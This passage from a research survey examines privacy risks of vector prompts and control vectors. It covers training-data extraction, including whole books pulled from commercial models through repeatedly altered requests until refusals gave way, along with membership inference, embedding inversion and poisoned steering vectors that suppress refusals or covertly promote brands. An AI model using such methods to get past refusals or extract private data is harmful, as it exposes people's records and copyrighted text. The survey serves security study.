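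They then tested unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen information without retraining it from scratch. Their main target was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget the Harry Potter books. On a 55-question quiz, the original model answered 34.5 per cent of the questions correctly and the altered one 3.6 per cent. With vector prompts, the altered model answered 30.9 per cent of the questions correctly in at least one of many attempts.

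A simpler method came close to matching this apparently near-full recovery. Schwinn and colleagues asked the altered model each question 100 times in plain text, with more random sampling, and the right answer appeared for 27.8 per cent of questions. The 30.9 per cent also depended on reading text from the model's intermediate layers, which a vector-prompt API would not return. With only the final output, the best vector attack reached 25.5 per cent, slightly less than repeated sampling. Combining vectors with repeated sampling gave the highest score, 38.2 per cent, so the vectors do seem to help.

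On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, the vectors made a bigger difference. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the answers and then made it unlearn some of them. They scored replies by the share of words in common with the right answer. Replies to ordinary prompts scored 0.26 to 0.28, and replies to prompts with vectors scored 0.49 to 0.54.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, dispute what such results prove. They also had full access to the weights, and by tuning vectors to produce a specific text, they could get almost any text they chose. One vector was enough to make a model print 150 random characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. No model had memorised those strings, so the information must have come from the vectors. One vector with 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each holds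 65,536 bits, far more than the roughly 980 bits in 150 random characters drawn from a set of 94.

Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on TOFU. Llama 2 needed an average of 2.95 vectors to give the right answer when it had been trained on the facts, and 3.07 when it had not. After unlearning by seven different methods, the averages were between 3.06 and 3.40, with no statistically significant differences. The test could not distinguish a model that had unlearned the facts from one that retained them or one that was never trained on them.

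This objection is decisive when an attacker tunes the vectors on the target text itself, because the attacker already has that text and learns nothing by getting it back. It is weaker against Schwinn and colleagues, who tuned their vectors towards an agreeable opening that did not contain the answer. Vectors tuned on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions still reached 28.6 per cent on the rest. The objection has little force against the benchmark studies, because they used separate passages for tuning and testing.

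Optimised text prompts can also supply answers that the model doesn't know. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this argument about a 100-token prefix that other researchers had optimised on fewer than ten examples. With the prefix, a model that was supposed to have unlearned hazardous biology scored nearly 55 per cent on a multiple-choice test. It is unclear whether the prefix revived old knowledge or supplied new hints.

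Recent work suggests that attackers can learn much about unlearned material without vectors or weights. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only text queries to a model and the data it was meant to retain. Refusals can leave traces of what a model was made to forget. In tests on three models, the method identified every forgotten subject and reconstructed up to 95 per cent of the forgotten questions. It aims to recover questions rather than answers, but even the name of a person who asked to be forgotten may be sensitive.

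### Learning or borrowing a prompt without the weights

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an extraction prompt from a model's outputs alone. The black-box tuning that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022 shows that such a search can work for ordinary tasks, such as sorting reviews, but it is uncertain how well it would work for extraction. The output of a sorting task provides a useful score for almost every candidate prompt. In extraction, an API that returns only text would often show just that the suffix failed to appear, so the attacker would learn little about which prompt came closer. The attacker would also need passages known to be in the training data. The lack of a published test may reflect these difficulties or the lack of closed services that accept vectors.

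An attacker might instead tune a prompt on an open model and use it on a closed one. Kim and colleagues ran the only transfer test found in this literature, using the phone-number prompt they had tuned on OPT-1.3B. The other OPT models take vectors of a different length, so the researchers replaced each vector with the nearest token and used the resulting text instead.

| Model that received the text | Average likelihood of the right number | Exact matches before | Exact matches after |
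|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 7.5 times higher | 0 | 0 |
| OPT-1.3B (the source) | 57.3 times higher | 5 | 3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.6 times higher | 14 | 15 |

The likelihoods rose a lot from tiny values, but the number of phone numbers recovered hardly changed. Even on the source model, the text version lost nearly all of the vectors' benefit. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes these prompts as transferable across models, which is true of the likelihoods but not of the exact matches. The test also has little bearing on vector interfaces, since a customer can already send text to a closed model.

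Vector prompts can be moved between models for ordinary tasks, with some help. *POST* describes a method that tunes the prompt on a small model distilled from the large one, then uses public data to help transfer it to the large model. This is meant to let customers tune prompts without showing their private data to the provider, although *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) found that the finished vectors can still leak some of that data. Neither paper tests whether a transferred prompt extracts the large model's training data. Yang, Fok and Thing had to retrain their prompt for each model and leave transfer to future work.

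The white-box results are therefore an upper estimate of what an outsider could do with the same methods. They show that some vectors make a model reproduce more memorised training data, but not that a customer of a closed model could find those vectors.

### What text prompts alone have extracted

Training data extraction began as a black-box attack. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) assumes an attacker who can only send inputs and see outputs, and who wants any memorised text rather than a particular passage. The target was GPT-2, whose weights were already public.

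Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extended extraction attacks to a commercial product, ChatGPT. Existing methods extracted gigabytes of training data from open models such as Pythia and GPT-Neo, but not from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to answer like an assistant. Asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could break this behaviour and make it output training data at 150 times its normal rate. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they compared the output with a large collection of internet text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

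The prompt was unrelated to the text that came out, so this attacker did not need a prefix. *Retracing the Past* (2025) builds on that work with inputs that make a model very uncertain about its next token. The method used no knowledge of the training data and reached extraction rates of up to 22.2 per cent on the open-weight model Llama 2 70B.

The strongest text-only extraction results concern whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 through ordinary API access, without logits or logprobs. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so a program sent randomly altered versions of the request until they complied.

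The 50-token test does not suit this setting, because chatbots rarely just complete a passage and small errors accumulate over a long text. Ahmed and colleagues instead added up the lengths of near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order, and divided the total by the length of the book. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation queries |
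|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 per cent of three other books, including *1984*. The researchers tried 13 books, most of which they chose because an open model had memorised them heavily, but most runs across all the models recovered 10 per cent or less. As expected, they recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training had ended. Each figure comes from a single run with settings that differed between models, so readers cannot use the table to rank the models by risk.

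Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. The results reflect the safeguards of that period, and newer models may do better or worse.

Famous books are an easy case because many copies circulate online, so a model may see the same text many times. The book results do not show how often text prompts could recover a private letter that appeared only once in the training data. A better search tool may matter most for text like that. The phone-number experiment is some evidence for this, since the text templates recovered almost nothing and the vectors recovered a little.

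A provider weighing vector prompts should therefore compare them with what text prompts can already extract from its own model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first Harry Potter book, text prompts recovered three quarters of the words for less than three dollars, which left little for vectors to add. GPT-4.1 is a better test of whether vectors add anything. It refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but the researchers drew out other memorised passages by starting again from the first sentences of later chapters. Schwinn and colleagues used vectors to suppress refusals in open models. Similar vectors might expose more of what a model like GPT-4.1 has memorised, if a customer could find them without the weights.

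Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. *Memorization* (2025) reports that Nasr's group later used fine-tuning to extract training data from commercial models. Fine-tuning lets customers benefit from gradients without seeing them, a benefit they would not get from a service that only accepts vectors. A provider that already sells fine-tuning may be taking a larger risk with its training data than vector prompts would add.

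## What vectors reveal when a service hands them out

A vector prompt carries traces of the examples used to tune it, such as a hospital's patient letters. Researchers have tested whether an outsider who obtains the prompt, or who can only query a model that uses it, can tell which records were used for tuning. Their results range from no better than chance to 100 per cent accuracy in one test on pictures.

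### How membership inference works

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a particular patient's letter, and wants to know whether it was in the tuning data. The answer alone can be harmful. If the hospital used only letters from cancer patients, a yes reveals the patient's diagnosis.

The simplest method uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on examples from its training data. The attacker guesses that any record with a low loss was in that data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this on an image classifier trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. The guesses were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. But among the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48 per cent of the guesses were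 right. Some pictures are easy, and a model has a low loss on them whether or not it was trained on them.

Carlini and colleagues therefore judge each record against its own baseline. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, works as follows:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains many "shadow" models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
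2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the record's right answer and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and another to the models that did not, with μ₀ and σ₀.
4. The attacker queries the target model, computes its φ, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

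Λ = N(φ; μ₁, σ₁²) / N(φ; μ₀, σ₀²)

If the ratio Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was a member.

Suppose the shadow models' values average 4 with a certain letter in their training data and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, so φ is log(0.98 / 0.02), or about 3.9. The ratio is about 6, meaning a model trained on the letter is about six times as likely to produce this value as one that wasn't. For a letter that is easier to predict, the two averages might be 4 and 3.9. The same 0.98 would then give a ratio of about 1, and the attacker couldn't use it to determine whether the model had trained on the letter.

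An attacker who targets a vector prompt can keep the base model fixed and tune shadow prompts, which takes much less computation than training whole models.

### How to read the scores

A strict threshold produces few false alarms but misses many members, and a lenient one does the reverse. Researchers often plot the share of members an attack catches against the share of non-members it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

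Average measures such as AUC can hide serious exposure. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies one in every thousand members with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, even though those few members are fully exposed. They recommend instead reporting the share of members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate. When only 0.1 per cent of non-members could be wrongly flagged, the loss method identified no members and LiRA identified 8.4 per cent, although their overall accuracy differed by less than five percentage points.

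Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when members are rare. Suppose an attack catches 10 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members. If half the candidates are members, about 91 per cent of the flagged records are members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the figure drops to about 9 per cent.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) retested LiRA on classifiers of images and purchase records. They made training members a smaller share of the records tested and used standard techniques to reduce overfitting. The attack became much weaker and its positive guesses less reliable, and the records it identified as most vulnerable changed from one training run to the next. Starting from a pre-trained model weakened the attack further. That is mildly encouraging for vector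 prompts, which always start from a pre-trained model, but the experiments did not test vector prompts.

### Attackers who see only a model's outputs

*Last One Standing* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of adapting a language model to private data: a vector prompt, LoRA, and in-context learning. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. In in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples in a text prompt. The attacker could query the adapted model and see the predicted words and their probabilities.

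Wen and colleagues tested the attack on DBPedia, a task of sorting articles into 14 categories. They set the false-positive rate at 1 per cent, where random guessing would identify 1 per cent of members. With GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack identified 1.1 per cent of members for vector prompts, 1.0 per cent for LoRA and 52 per cent for in-context learning. They attribute the difference to the number of examples, which was 800 for vector prompts, 300 for LoRA and four for in-context learning. Leakage from in-context learning fell when they used eight examples instead of four. A customer who replaces a text prompt full of examples with a vector prompt may therefore expose those examples less.

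This comparison used the loss method, an attack that performs poorly at low false-positive rates, so the near-chance result for vector prompts could reflect a weak attack as much as a safe prompt. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, which introduced the POST method for moving prompts between models, gives some support for the weak-attack explanation. It reports the results of running LiRA against prompts of 100 vectors tuned for RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model. The AUC was 0.561 on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and 0.552 on another dataset, Arisetv, where the attack caught 1.9 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

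These figures are modest but above chance, and a more thorough attack might raise them. The researchers used eight shadow models, while Carlini and colleagues used 256 in most of their tests.

An outsider can also copy what a tuned prompt does without learning anything about individual records. With about 1,000 queries on DBPedia, Wen and colleagues trained a copy that gave the same answer as the target more than 80 per cent of the time. Their attacker knew the base model and needed only the target's answers. All three ways of adapting the model were vulnerable, so the weakness is not specific to vectors.

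### Attackers who hold the prompt

Attackers who have the learned numbers themselves get much stronger results. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, studied a prompt for image models that is similar to a vector prompt. It is a border of learned pixel values, 30 pixels wide, which the user adds to every picture. The border contains 69,840 numbers, equal to 0.08 per cent of the number of weights in the largest model they tested. The attacker gets the border from the provider and can run the same pre-trained model.

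On AFAD, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, the best attack correctly classified 93.2 per cent of pictures as in or out of the tuning data, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer facts about the tuning data as a whole from the border alone. It always correctly distinguished borders tuned on 500 pictures from those tuned on 2,000. On two collections of faces, it was 80.5 to 99.75 per cent accurate at distinguishing tuning data with 30 per cent men from data with 70 per cent. A company might want to keep such facts secret even if nobody could identify anyone in the data.

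In *Your Prompts Are Not Safe*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues went further and inferred membership from the prompt without any output from the target model. They studied vision-language models, which have one encoder for text and another for pictures. Training gives a picture and its description similar vectors. In their scenario, a provider tunes a prompt of 16 vectors on a customer's labelled pictures, and an attacker intercepts the prompt when the provider sends it back.

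The PIPRA method relies on the observation that a tuned prompt ends up closer to its own training pictures than to others. The attacker first tunes shadow prompts on other pictures and trains a classifier to recognise this closeness. To test whether a picture was used to tune an intercepted prompt, the attacker runs the prompt and the picture's true label through a public model's text encoder and the picture through its image encoder, then gives both results to the classifier.

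Across nine image datasets, PIPRA's average AUC was 0.876. On Caltech101, which contains pictures of everyday objects and animals, its accuracy was 90.37 per cent. Depending on the dataset, it identified between 14.3 and 31.6 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and between 5.3 and 11.3 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

PIPRA was less accurate when the attacker had to guess the target's model or use a different kind of data. On Caltech101, accuracy was between 87 and 100 per cent when the attacker and target used the same pre-trained model and between 67 and 83 per cent when they did not. In Bian and colleagues' results, accuracy fell from between 79 and 96 per cent with matching data to mostly between 65 and 80 per cent with mismatched data, a larger loss than the minimal effect they describe.

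The method also needs a text encoder and an image encoder that map to a shared space. A text-only language model has no such pair, so the attack would need substantial changes before anyone could try it on the vector prompts that Yang and colleagues consider. The attack still shows that hiding a model's outputs cannot protect the tuning data once someone else has the prompt.

### Why the results differ so much

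| Study | Data | What the attacker has | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Text | Predicted words and probabilities | Loss threshold | 1.1% of members caught at 1% false positives |
| *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* | Text | The model's confidence in the right answer | LiRA, eight shadow models | AUC of 0.561 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pictures | The prompt and the pre-trained model | Thresholds on the model's predictions | 93.2% accuracy on one dataset |
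| Bian and colleagues | Pictures | The prompt and a public model | Classifier trained on shadow prompts | Average AUC of 0.876, and 90.37% accuracy on one dataset |

The last column mixes accuracy, AUC and the share of members caught, so not all of its figures can be compared directly. But the gap remains on a shared measure. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the attacks on text prompts caught 1 to 2 per cent of members, while PIPRA caught at least 14 per cent.

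Overfitting probably explains much of this. A prompt overfits when it works better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones, and most membership attacks detect that difference. Wu and colleagues measured overfitting as the gap between accuracy on the tuning data and on new data, and its correlation with the attack's success was 0.89. They made 1,000 passes through their 2,000 pictures, whereas Wen and colleagues made five passes through their examples. When Wu's group used 5,000 pictures instead of 2,000 on one dataset, the attack's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 64.0 per cent. PIPRA's targets learned from only four pictures per category, over 200 passes.

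In some of Wu's tests, an attacker who had to use a different pre-trained model did no better than guessing. A simpler attack, which only checked whether the target model classified the picture correctly, was unaffected, but it required the target's outputs. Someone who obtained a prompt for a closed language model would not have the model's weights, so Wu's results on pictures probably overstate what that person could do.

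Both studies with high scores used pictures and both with low scores used text, but the effect of data type is harder to judge because no study ran the same attack on both types. A language-model prompt tuned on 50 patient letters for hundreds of passes might leak far more than the prompts in these text experiments.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let M be a tuning procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

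Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To apply this to membership inference, let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to call a record a member. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the inequality becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no attack can identify more than about 2.7 per cent of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is far above 100 per cent, so the guarantee rules out nothing at that false-positive rate. Jebreel and Sánchez consider only ε values of 1 or less meaningful.

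*Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) introduced PromptDPSGD, a way of tuning vector prompts with differential privacy. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every example and shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, which limits each example's influence. It then adds random noise to the total before updating the vectors. On simpler tasks, this worked as well as fine-tuning a whole model with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee also covers anything a recipient later does with the finished vectors.

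In the POST experiments, tuning with ε = 8 lowered LiRA's AUC on SST-2 from 0.561 to 0.526. Since the formal limit is so loose at that setting, this protection is an experimental finding about one attack and not a consequence of the guarantee. The researchers also measured the cost in accuracy on four classification tasks with Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Tuned on the large model | The same with ε = 8 | Transferred with POST | The same with ε = 8 |
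|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Tweet | 72.0% | 62.4% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Arisetv | 93.5% | 83.7% | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| MPQA | 92.4% | 86.0% | 87.4% | 80.2% |

Differential privacy lowered scores by between 4 and 10 percentage points when the researchers tuned the prompt directly on the large model. It lowered them by between 0.1 and 7 points with POST, which here tuned the prompt on a two-layer version of the model. The loss was smaller partly because POST's scores were lower to begin with. All the private prompts still beat the large model without a tuned prompt, which scored between 44.5 and 78.7 per cent.

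Differentially private training may make prompts less useful when the dataset is small. Wu and colleagues could not keep their visual prompts useful with it even at ε = 20, and suspected that they had too few pictures. Adding noise to the finished prompt worked better. On one dataset, a moderate amount brought all their membership attacks close to chance while leaving the prompt usable, even when the attacker knew about the noise and trained on noisy prompts. But hiding the proportion of men in the data took so much noise that the prompts became useless.

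### Recovering text from its embedding

A text-embedding service's main product is a single vector that summarises the meaning of a sentence or paragraph, whereas a token embedding inside a language model represents only one token. Companies store text embeddings for search and recommendation, and some assume that the vectors conceal the original words.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues published vec2text, a method that often recovers the original text from its vector. One network turns the vector into a first guess at the text. The attacker sends the guess to the same embedding service, and a second network compares the new vector with the target and revises the guess. After several rounds, the guess may match the original exactly. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), the method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts in its strongest setting.

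Elaasar and Lopes applied vec2text to newer commercial embedding models. They trained the two networks for each model on about 8.8 million short web passages, then tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters with up to five rounds of correction. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Embedding model | Numbers in each vector | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
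|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 1,024 | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an open model | 768 | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health figures need careful interpretation because the texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records, and had repetitive openings such as "What are the symptoms of". Many inexact reconstructions also scored as similar to the original on an automated measure, but Elaasar and Lopes did not check how often names or numbers were recovered correctly.

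Their attacker can query the embedding model, as any customer can. Training the networks for OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. More recent methods need less preparation. The survey *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which requires no training beforehand and no leaked examples. A language model writes candidate sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose vectors best match the target vector. All the reconstruction attacks in the survey require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

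According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), an older method called the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack converts the leaked vector into a vector prompt for a language model, which then writes out the text. The attacker runs that model, so the attack doesn't require a provider that accepts vectors.

Recovering text from an embedding is very different from recovering records from a vector prompt. An embedding service computes each vector from one text by a fixed procedure, so an attacker can check each guess by repeating the procedure on it. Prompt tuning blends many examples into one set of vectors, so the attacker cannot check a guess about one example without knowing the others. The membership attacks above test whether a record the attacker already has was used in training, and do not reconstruct any records.

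### Copying an embedding model

An imitator can also copy what an embedding service does by training another model to return the same vectors. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) says this costs a fraction of what training the original does, and *From Essence to Defense* (2025) cites copies that outperformed their originals on some tasks.

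A service that returns vectors gives an imitator unusually detailed answers to learn from. At 16 bits per number, a vector with 1,536 coordinates holds 24,576 bits, about 1,400 times as many as a single generated token.

Providers cannot easily stop a paying customer from saving the vectors, so researchers have looked for ways to prove theft afterwards. A provider can add a faint pattern, or watermark, to the vectors it returns. *RegionMarker* (2025) explains that a model that learns from those vectors inherits the pattern. The provider can then look for it in a competitor's service. The watermark has to leave the vectors useful to honest customers, survive attempts to remove it, and rarely be detected by mistake in a model that did not learn from the vectors.

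Watermarks that resist removal have proved difficult to design. Shetty (2025), in *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, examined schemes such as EmbMarker, which alters a vector when the text contains words from a secret list. An imitator can paraphrase each text several times and average the resulting vectors. Paraphrasing often drops the secret words, which weakens the watermark. This attack defeated the existing schemes in most of Shetty's tests. Shetty then developed WET, which applies a secret linear transformation to every vector. To check a suspected copy, the provider reverses the transformation and compares the results with its original vectors. This method detected copies nearly perfectly, even after paraphrasing.

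### Why these attacks say little about accepting vectors

An attacker can reverse or imitate a text embedding only if the service returns a vector. Under Yang and colleagues' proposal, customers would send vectors and receive ordinary text, so nobody would get an embedding to reverse or a large set of vectors to train on. A provider that already sells text embeddings faces these risks whether or not its language model accepts vector prompts.

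The attacks on vector prompts threaten the examples used to tune the prompt, not the provider's weights or training data. A customer who tunes a prompt elsewhere and uploads it reveals some information about those examples to the provider and to anyone who intercepts the file. Differentially private tuning can limit what the file reveals.

If a service accepts vectors, anyone with an account could run a stolen vector prompt on it, which a text-only service doesn't allow. The customer who tuned the prompt would bear most of that risk, and would have good reason to guard the file as carefully as the data used to tune it.

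## Control vectors added inside the model

A vector prompt enters a model at the same point as text, and every layer then runs as usual. A control vector changes the activations that pass between layers, so a service that accepts one gives its customers a different kind of access. Yang and colleagues do not ask for this access, but a few hosted services already offer it. Researchers have documented several risks in experiments on open models whose weights they had.

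### How a control vector works

Recall that a control vector v is usually a model's average activation on texts that show some trait minus its average on texts that lack it. At run time the operator replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h̃ = h + α·v

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2. Two texts with bullet points give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 0), and the same texts without bullet points give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the control vector v = (3, 0). The second coordinate depends on the topic, so it cancels out. Adding v at a strength of 0.5 changes an activation of (2, 4) to (3.5, 4), which the later layers process like any other activation.

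The cancellation is imperfect, so v may carry more than the intended trait. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by using pairs that differ only in the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Other researchers find control vectors by gradient descent, or by training a small classifier on the activations. All these methods require reading the model's activations, which a closed model's customers cannot do.

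### What an API would have to expose

A provider could offer control vectors in a weaker or stronger form.

| What the API exposes | What the customer chooses | What the provider keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Named features | A label, such as "formal tone", and how far to raise or lower it | The vectors and the layers |
| A strength setting | One number, α | The vector and the layer |
| Arbitrary vectors at arbitrary layers | All d numbers, the layer and the strength | At most, a limit on size |

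Goodfire's Ember, now deprecated, offered named features. With named features or a strength setting, customers can move the activations only in directions that the provider picked and can test beforehand. A large catalogue of features weakens this protection, because customers can combine features in ways that nobody has tested. If the catalogue had as many independent directions at one layer as the activations have dimensions, and the provider didn't limit their strengths, every possible vector would match some combination of features. But a customer who didn't know the features' vectors couldn't tell which combination would produce a given vector.

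Only the last option gives customers direct write access to the activations, because they set the numbers themselves. Neuronpedia allows this on open models.

The standard black-box setting does not cover control vectors added inside the model. It rules out seeing the weights, gradients and activations, and assumes that customers can change the activations only by changing the input. Yang and colleagues rely on this assumption when they argue that vector prompts leave the model's mapping from inputs to outputs unchanged. With a control vector at layer 20, the layers above it may receive activations that no prompt would produce. A provider that had tested its model only with prompts would know little about how it behaves with those activations.

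The model can still be described as a black box if the control vector is counted as part of the input. The limit of log₂ V bits per output token then still holds, but it is as loose here as it is for text.

Being able to add a vector inside the model doesn't let a customer read its activations. The customer still sees only the model's answer, so they would have to get a useful vector from someone who can read the activations, or find one by trial and error.

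### Effects on refusals

Li and colleagues tested whether control vectors for ordinary traits also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. They used six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination. They sent each model harmful requests from a public benchmark, either as written or with one of two simple jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past refusals). A language model classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

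Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the share of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was typically under 15 points. The direction of the change was hard to guess from the name of the trait. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them refuse more harmful requests.

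Li and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' overlap with a "refusal direction", which they compute by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Vectors strengthened refusals if they pointed partly along this direction and weakened them if they pointed partly against it. With one of the jailbreaks, this overlap accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none of it in the smallest model.

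They then removed the overlap from each vector before using it. With r̂ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

Subtracting r̂ from the vectors removed between 11 and 25 per cent of their effect on safety, depending on the model. If overlap with r̂ were the whole cause, the figure should have been close to 100 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers restore what the subtraction removed. Either way, a provider could not make customers' vectors safe just by subtracting one known direction.

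A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which overlapped with the refusal direction, also made Qwen models refuse harmless questions much more often.

These results concern misuse more than leakage, because an unsafe answer does not have to contain private information. But refusals also stop some models from reciting memorised text, so a vector that weakens refusals could expose training data.

### Malicious vectors passed between users

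People share control vectors, and the texts used to compute them, on public sites such as Hugging Face. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that someone can tamper with the texts so that the resulting vector still has its advertised effect but also suppresses refusals.

The attacker starts with 20 pairs of harmless texts for a trait such as answering in Spanish. A program uses the model's gradients to find word swaps that turn the vector against the refusal direction, with at most five swaps in each text. About 120 swaps across the 40 texts were enough. Most look innocent, such as "describe" for "write" or "message" for "letter".

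The tests covered four traits on each of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20 to 55 per cent of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. The share of harmless answers that showed the advertised trait changed by at most 11 percentage points, so a user who tried the vector on ordinary questions would notice little.

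Recomputing the vector from the published texts would not expose the fraud, because the texts themselves are poisoned. Reading them would not help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts when Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked it to audit them.

Subtracting the refusal direction worked much better here than in Li's tests, undoing about 82 per cent of the damage on average. This is probably because the attacker had optimised the poisoned vectors against that single direction, whereas the trait vectors in Li's audit also affected refusals in other ways. In a further test on one trait, an attacker who kept the overlap below a fixed limit to avoid detection recovered at most 9 per cent of the lost effect.

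A shared file can also contain more than a vector. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a plug-in with two vectors and a small controller that chooses between the vectors based on the model's activations. The plug-in strengthens refusals of harmful requests, which is its advertised purpose, but it also promotes a brand when users ask about shopping.

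The plug-in was tested on five open models and six brands. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers to neutral shopping questions that mentioned Coca-Cola rose from 26.7 to 97.8 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 84 to 98 per cent. Models mention famous brands even without the plug-in, so the increase in mentions is more informative than the final figure. That increase ranged from 18 to 87 percentage points across all the models and brands. A defence that filters unusual changes to the activations reduced the hijacking rate by 80 per cent in the set-up tested.

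Yan and colleagues also audited eight popular programs for sharing or applying control vectors. None checked a digital signature or a file's hash, which would reveal tampering. All let a plug-in read and write activations at any layer, and four could run hidden code when a user loaded a file.

In both studies the victim is the person who loads the file, or anyone who uses that person's application. The attacker needs the weights of the model that the victim uses, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues state that their attack does not apply to closed APIs. Neither attack extracts anything secret from the provider's model. If a closed service did accept arbitrary vectors, its customers would face the same danger from files they downloaded elsewhere. However, the plug-in's switching would work only if the service also ran customers' code, because switching between two vectors requires code as well as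 the vectors themselves.

### Personal data that leaks out of the model

Control vectors can also make a model reveal more of what it has memorised. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, looked for vectors that make a model output more names, email addresses and phone numbers whatever the prompt. Their attacker has the weights but none of the training data. The model first generates 200,000 texts, and software marks the personal details in them, whether real or invented. Gradient descent then finds vectors that make the marked words more likely.

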